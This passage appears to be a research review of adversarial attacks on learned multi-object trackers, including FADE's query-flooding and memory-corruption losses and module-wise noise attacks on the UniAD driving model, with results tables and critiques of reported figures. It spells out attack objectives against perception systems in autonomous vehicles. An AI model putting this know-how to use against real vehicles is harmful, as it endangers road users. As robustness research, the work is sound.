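AdvTraj works because SORT and its relatives share a hand-written motion model and matching rule. Trackers built on track queries replace the Kalman filter and the separate matching step with one network that detects objects and carries their identities forward in learned vectors, so an error in a vector can persist into later frames. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which one perturbed image made a tracker lose every pedestrian in view for about 15 frames, although the following images were clean. The paper's attack, FADE, targets trackers that draw 2D boxes in ordinary video. For 3D multi-object tracking, the closest evidence comes from attacks on UniAD, a driving model that tracks objects from camera images.

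### What a track query carries forward

MUTR3D, a 3D multi-object tracker by Zhang and colleagues, gives each query a feature vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a reference point $\mathbf{c}$, which marks the object's approximate 3D position. It updates both in each frame.

1. It projects every reference point into the cameras and reads the image features at those spots.
2. It uses these features to update the vector and the point, and repeats this over several layers. The queries also exchange information, which helps to stop two of them from reporting the same object.
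3. Along with the box and its confidence score, it reads a velocity from each vector.
4. It drops queries added in this frame if they score below 0.4, and older ones if they have scored below 0.35 for five frames in a row.
5. It moves each remaining reference point to where the object should be in the next frame.

If the vehicle carrying the cameras stands still, the last step is

$$\mathbf{c}_{t+1} = \mathbf{c}_t + \mathbf{v}_t\,\Delta t ,$$

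where $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the velocity that the network read from the query. Each query also has a memory bank, a short queue of its own earlier vectors, which MUTR3D mixes into the current one.

A perturbation can therefore affect later frames in several ways. If it makes the velocity wrong by 4 m/s, the next reference point will be 2 metres off after the half-second between annotated nuScenes frames, and the tracker will read image features from the wrong place. If another car is there, the query may start tracking that car and give it the first car's identity number. The distorted vector also enters the memory bank, where it can affect updates after the images are clean again.

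How long the error lasts depends on how the network updates its state. Let $\mathbf{h}_t = F(\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{X}_t)$ be that update, with $\mathbf{h}$ as the query's state and $\mathbf{X}$ as the image features. If each clean frame shrinks a small error $\mathbf{e}$ by a factor $\rho$, then after $k$ clean frames

$$\|\mathbf{e}_{t+k}\| \approx \rho^k\, \|\mathbf{e}_t\| .$$

After 15 frames, almost none of the error remains if $\rho = 0.5$, but a fifth remains if $\rho = 0.9$. Zhang and colleagues trained MUTR3D on three-frame clips, so training did little to make the network correct errors that take longer than that to matter. The formula stops applying once a query has switched to another object or dropped out, because clean images then don't tend to bring it back.

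AB3DMOT also carries errors forward in its Kalman filter, but its detector processes each frame independently. In MUTR3D, only the new queries are independent of earlier frames. A new query can detect a lost car again, but it gives the car a new identity number. The five-frame rule can keep the old query in the wrong place for up to 2.5 seconds at two frames per second.

### Flooding the tracker with false queries

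FADE computes its perturbations using PGD, with full access to the victim tracker. It can change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Bouzidi and colleagues wrote two losses for it, and each run uses one.

The first, temporal query flooding, exploits the limit on how many queries a tracker can carry into the next frame. For example, a tracker with room for five queries might be following four people with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If an attack creates three false queries that score 0.95, the tracker keeps those three and the first two people. The other two lose their tracks, even though the attack did nothing to hide them.

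To produce such queries, FADE takes the ones that currently match no object and pushes their confidence $s_i$ towards 1 by reducing the average of $(1 - s_i)^2$. (The printed algorithm steps in the direction that raises this loss, presumably a sign error.) False queries that vanish after one frame would do little harm, so two more terms try to make them last. One makes a false query look like a cheap match for a real object. If $C_{ij}$ is the cost of matching false query $i$ to object $j$, this term averages

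$$-\log \sum_i e^{-C_{ij}}$$

over the objects. The expression is a smooth stand-in for the lowest cost: for costs of 1, 3 and 5 it gives 0.86. The other term turns the state of each false query towards the states that real tracks had in the previous frame, so that it looks like the return of a known person.

Tests that left out some of these terms suggest that their value depends on the tracker. On MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, the confidence term alone lowered the HOTA of the tracker MeMOTR from 67.4 to 41.0, while the full loss lowered it to 41.4. For the tracker Samba, HOTA was 51.5 with the confidence term alone and 45.5 with the full loss. Most of that further drop came from the cost term, since HOTA was 53.1 without it. The reason is unclear, because query trackers normally match queries to objects by cost only during training.

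### Corrupting its memory

The second strategy, temporal memory corruption, adds no false objects. It attacks the queries that are following real people, with two terms to minimise:

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{t},\, \mathbf{h}_i^{t-1}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big\|\mathbf{h}_i^{t}\big\|^2 .$$

The first makes a query's state point in a different direction from its state one frame earlier. The second shrinks the state towards zero, which leaves less information in it. An attacker can optimize both directly with gradients because every step from the pixels to the state is differentiable, unlike in AB3DMOT, where Hungarian matching blocks the gradient.

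Most of the attack's effect comes from the loss term that changes the direction. Without that term, Samba's HOTA on MOT17 was 61.6, close to its clean score of 62.9, compared with 48.0 under the full loss. Without the shrinking term, it was 52.3. On MeMOTR and another tracker, CO-MOT, the shrinking term made almost no difference.

### Results by tracker

Bouzidi and colleagues tested five trackers on MOT17, which has about 21 people per frame, and MOT20, which has about 150. They also ran six other attacks, including plain PGD, the tracker hijacking of Jia and colleagues, and Daedalus, which makes detectors return masses of false boxes. The table shows HOTA, with the strongest of these six attacks in the "best other" column.

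| | MOT17: clean | Best other | Flooding | Memory | MOT20: clean | Best other | Flooding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 55.1 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 69.6 | 44.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 52.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
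| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

MeMOTR's score on MOT20 falls the most, from 69.6 to 37.7 under memory corruption, and its identity switches rise to more than ten times the clean rate. MeMOTR keeps a long-term memory of each track, and Samba has a learned model of how each track's state develops. FADE clearly outperforms every other attack only on these two trackers, by about 7 points on MeMOTR in MOT20 and 5 to 7 points on Samba. This fits the argument that elaborate memory introduces an additional weakness.

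There is little evidence that the other three trackers have a special weakness. On MOTRv2, Daedalus did as well as FADE, with 29.25 against FADE's 29.64 on MOT20. That may be because MOTRv2 gets its first boxes from a separate detector, which is what Daedalus was designed to attack. For MOTR on MOT17, the Daedalus, hijacking and F&F attacks and both versions of FADE all ended between 45.9 and 46.6, so the choice of objective hardly mattered. On MOT20, a blurring attack did more damage to MOTR than either version of FADE.

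There is no random-noise control, but the hijacking attack gives a rough idea of how much harm a perturbation not designed for the tracker can do. Jia and colleagues designed the attack to mislead a Kalman filter, which MeMOTR doesn't have, yet it still lowered MeMOTR's HOTA on MOT20 by 12 points.

The figures don't clearly support the explanation for flooding either. If false queries use up a limited budget, flooding should do more harm in MOT20, where real people already take up more of it. It did on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT. But the loss on MOTR was about the same on both datasets, and on MeMOTR it fell from 26 points to 12. (Samba's result on MOT20 is unreliable. HOTA can be at most the square root of the detection score times the association score, and the reported values of 12.4 and 66.3 would allow no more than 28.7.)

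In the case with the 15-frame outage, flooding made MeMOTR drop the false tracks along with the real ones. If the false tracks had only crowded out the real ones, the false tracks should have remained in the next frame. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the outage to damaged query states, so the two strategies seem less distinct than their descriptions suggest.

It is also hard to tell from these scores how much harm a single attacked frame does. Each perturbation covers one frame. MOT17's videos run for several hundred frames, so one outage of 15 frames would remove a few per cent of the boxes. MeMOTR's detection score fell much further, from 57.9 to 34.8, so either more than one frame per video must have been attacked or most outages must have lasted far longer than the one in the example.

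### Transfer follows shared ancestry

For transfer, Bouzidi and colleagues perturbed three frames at a time instead of one. The table shows HOTA on MOT17 under the flooding attack, with white-box results in italics. The memory attack's transfer results were within 3.3 points of these.

| Surrogate | MOTR | MOTRv2 | MeMOTR | Samba | CO-MOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 58.6 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 58.2 |
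| MOTR | *42.7* | 52.0 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.5 |
| MOTRv2 | 42.8 | *28.0* | 60.1 | 56.6 | 44.8 |
| MeMOTR | 46.3 | 53.8 | *29.1* | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Samba | 47.7 | 53.9 | 56.5 | *36.3* | 52.1 |
| CO-MOT | 42.7 | 49.6 | 60.3 | 56.3 | *27.0* |

Perturbations from every surrogate model degraded every victim tracker, but all victims except MOTR lost far less than under a white-box attack. MeMOTR lost 38 points to perturbations computed on MeMOTR itself and 7 to 11 points to those computed on other models.

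Much of the transferred damage may not depend on the surrogate. MeMOTR ended at 60.1 to 60.3 whether the perturbation came from MOTR, MOTRv2 or CO-MOT. Perturbations from three different trackers would be unlikely to have such similar effects if each exploited a specific weakness in MeMOTR, so a general sensitivity to perturbed images seems more likely. If so, only the further loss of about 4 points with Samba as the surrogate comes from a shared design. By the same comparison, CO-MOT loses about 7 extra points when the surrogate is MOTRv2, which relies on similar outside help with detection. Testing random noise on the same three frames would show how much of the remaining loss is general.

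Bouzidi and colleagues call robust transfer between architectures an open challenge. FADE isn't universal either, because it computes a new perturbation for each attacked frame. Each one takes about three seconds on a desktop graphics card. Bouzidi's team suggests optimising against several trackers at once to find universal perturbations.

The perturbations also depend on fairly exact pixel values. When Bouzidi and colleagues added random noise to the attacked images as a defence, MeMOTR's HOTA under flooding rose from 41.4 to 63.4, most of the way back to 67.4. Under memory corruption it recovered only to 57.0, and MOTR hardly recovered at all. The noise was about three times as strong as the perturbation limit and may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but there are no scores for clean images with the defence on. The attack also did not account for the defence, so an attacker who knew about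 it could probably lower the scores further.

### UniAD: noise on images and noise between modules

UniAD links five tasks: tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, predicting which space other road users will occupy, and planning. Its modules pass queries to each other, and its tracking module also keeps queries from frame to frame. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, attacked it on the nuScenes validation set by adding noise to the camera images and to the signals between modules. If $M_i$ is the $i$-th module and $\mathbf{Q}_{i-1}$ its normal input, the module instead computes

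$$\tilde{\mathbf{Q}}_i = M_i\big(\tilde{\mathbf{Q}}_{i-1} + \mathbf{N}_{i-1}\big),$$

starting from the images, $\tilde{\mathbf{Q}}_0 = \mathbf{Q}_0$. There are five noise terms. One goes on the images, and the others go on the tracked objects' features, the map features, the forecast states of other road users and the vehicle's own intended motion. The attack updates all five together over ten gradient steps, to raise the sum of the five tasks' losses.

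Wang and colleagues compared this with two attacks that perturb only the images. One computes new noise for each input, and the other reuses a single perturbation for every input.

| | AMOTA | Recall | Identity switches | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36.7% | 44.9% | 442 | 1.09 m |
| Image noise, reused | 23.1% | 9.5% | 224 | 1.31 m |
| Image noise, recomputed | 0.8% | 5.1% | 325 | 2.90 m |
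| Noise on images and between modules | 0.0% | 5.1% | 2,706 | 5.37 m |

The row for reused noise is a direct test of a universal perturbation on 3D multi-object tracking, though it uses cameras and assumes full access to the model. The drop rate in AMOTA is 37%, compared with 98% when the attacker recomputes the noise.

But AMOTA may understate the damage from the reused noise. An AMOTA of 23.1%, averaged over recall levels from 10% to 100%, is possible only if the tracker can reach a recall of about 30%, but the reported recall is 9.5%. The two figures may come from different confidence thresholds. If they don't, one of them is wrong, and measured by recall, the reused noise was nearly as harmful as the recomputed noise.

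The number of identity switches is even less informative here. It dropped under both image attacks because the tracker detected almost no objects and so had few identities to switch.

Image noise alone destroyed tracking, reducing AMOTA to 0.8%. Adding noise between the modules nearly doubled the planning error. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark that includes the same kind of attack, separates the effects by adding noise at one stage at a time. Only the image noise lowered UniAD's tracking score, by 56.9 points on average. This is expected, because the other noise enters after the tracking module has finished.

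The same experiments show that worse tracking doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. Image noise that *RobustE2E* optimised against the tracker lowered AMOTA more than noise optimised against the planner, but it degraded the planned route less. An attack study that reports only AMOTA could therefore misjudge which of two perturbations is more dangerous.

Camera noise represents a perturbation that could in principle reach the model from outside, but an attacker would need control of the vehicle's software to alter the features that pass from the tracker to the forecasting module. With that control, the attacker could change the planned route directly. Noise on internal signals is therefore better understood as a test of how well later modules handle bad input. The 0.0% in the last row of the table should not count as evidence that an outside attacker gains anything from the links between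 modules.

*RobustE2E* reports that UniAD's AMOTA fell from 57.6% to 14.8% on average across its tests. Its clean score for UniAD is 21 points higher than the one Wang and colleagues report on the same validation set, so the absolute losses in the two studies can't be compared.

Researchers have also trained driving models with module-wise noise, hoping to make them more robust. For tracking, the image noise should be the useful part, because training with noise added after the tracker mainly helps later modules tolerate errors. Training on perturbed images often lowers accuracy on clean ones, so a fair test would report AMOTA for both the original and the trained model, with and without an attack.

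### Later work on driving models

Studies that attack complete driving models have mostly measured driving rather than tracking. *RobustE2E* computed universal noise on nuScenes images and added it to the camera views of another model, ST-P3, in the CARLA simulator. ST-P3's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for errors such as collisions, fell from 88.2 to 29.5. This is transfer from recorded streets to simulated ones, but ST-P3 has no multi-object tracker, and the comparison did not include a run with random noise.

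*UniAda* (2026) also looks for universal perturbations, in this case against models that predict steering and speed directly from images. Its perturbations caused one of these models, CILRS, to make steering errors of at least 28 degrees on 45% of the test images. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues test driving agents in CARLA under black-box attacks that blur the image, distort it or add ghost objects.

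### From image trackers to MUTR3D

MUTR3D has the general weakness that FADE exploits. It carries learned states forward, keeps a memory bank for each query, and lets gradients pass from those states back to the pixels. A memory-corruption attack therefore needs little change to run on it. The collapse of UniAD's tracking suggests that camera-based 3D trackers of this design are fragile when an attacker perturbs the images, but the UniAD results don't show that errors persist, because they don't measure recovery on clean frames after an attack.

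Flooding is less certain to carry over to these trackers. In the tracker Zhang and colleagues describe, the number of queries changes from frame to frame, and the tracker drops an old query when its own scores are low, regardless of how other queries score. False queries could add false tracks and disturb real ones, because queries exchange information, but they would not take the places of real tracks.

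Because of its reference point, a query with a scrambled vector still reads its features from about the right place, which may help it recover. A false velocity moves the reference point to the wrong place, but FADE's losses don't target velocity, so an attack designed for 3D could be stronger than a direct copy of FADE.

The duration of an outage also depends on the time between frames. A 15-frame outage lasts half a second in video at 30 frames a second, but would last 7.5 seconds in MUTR3D, which works on nuScenes frames half a second apart. It is unknown whether recovery takes a similar number of frames, because each new nuScenes frame differs much more from the last and may overwrite more of the old state.

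MUTR3D also makes many errors without an attack. Its AMOTA on the nuScenes validation set is 29.4%, less than half that of the LiDAR tracker CenterPoint, and it makes 3,822 identity switches, compared with CenterPoint's 562. A short outage could easily go unnoticed among so many errors.

Zhang and colleagues have already built most of what is needed to test directly whether query propagation is the weakness. To evaluate MUTR3D, they compared it with Kalman-filter trackers that use DETR3D, the detector that supplied MUTR3D's initial weights. An experimenter could perturb one frame for both kinds of tracker, leave the following frames clean, and count the frames until each object regains the identity number it had before the attack. If query propagation is the weakness, MUTR3D should take longer to recover than the Kalman trackers, and longer than it does after random noise of the same size.
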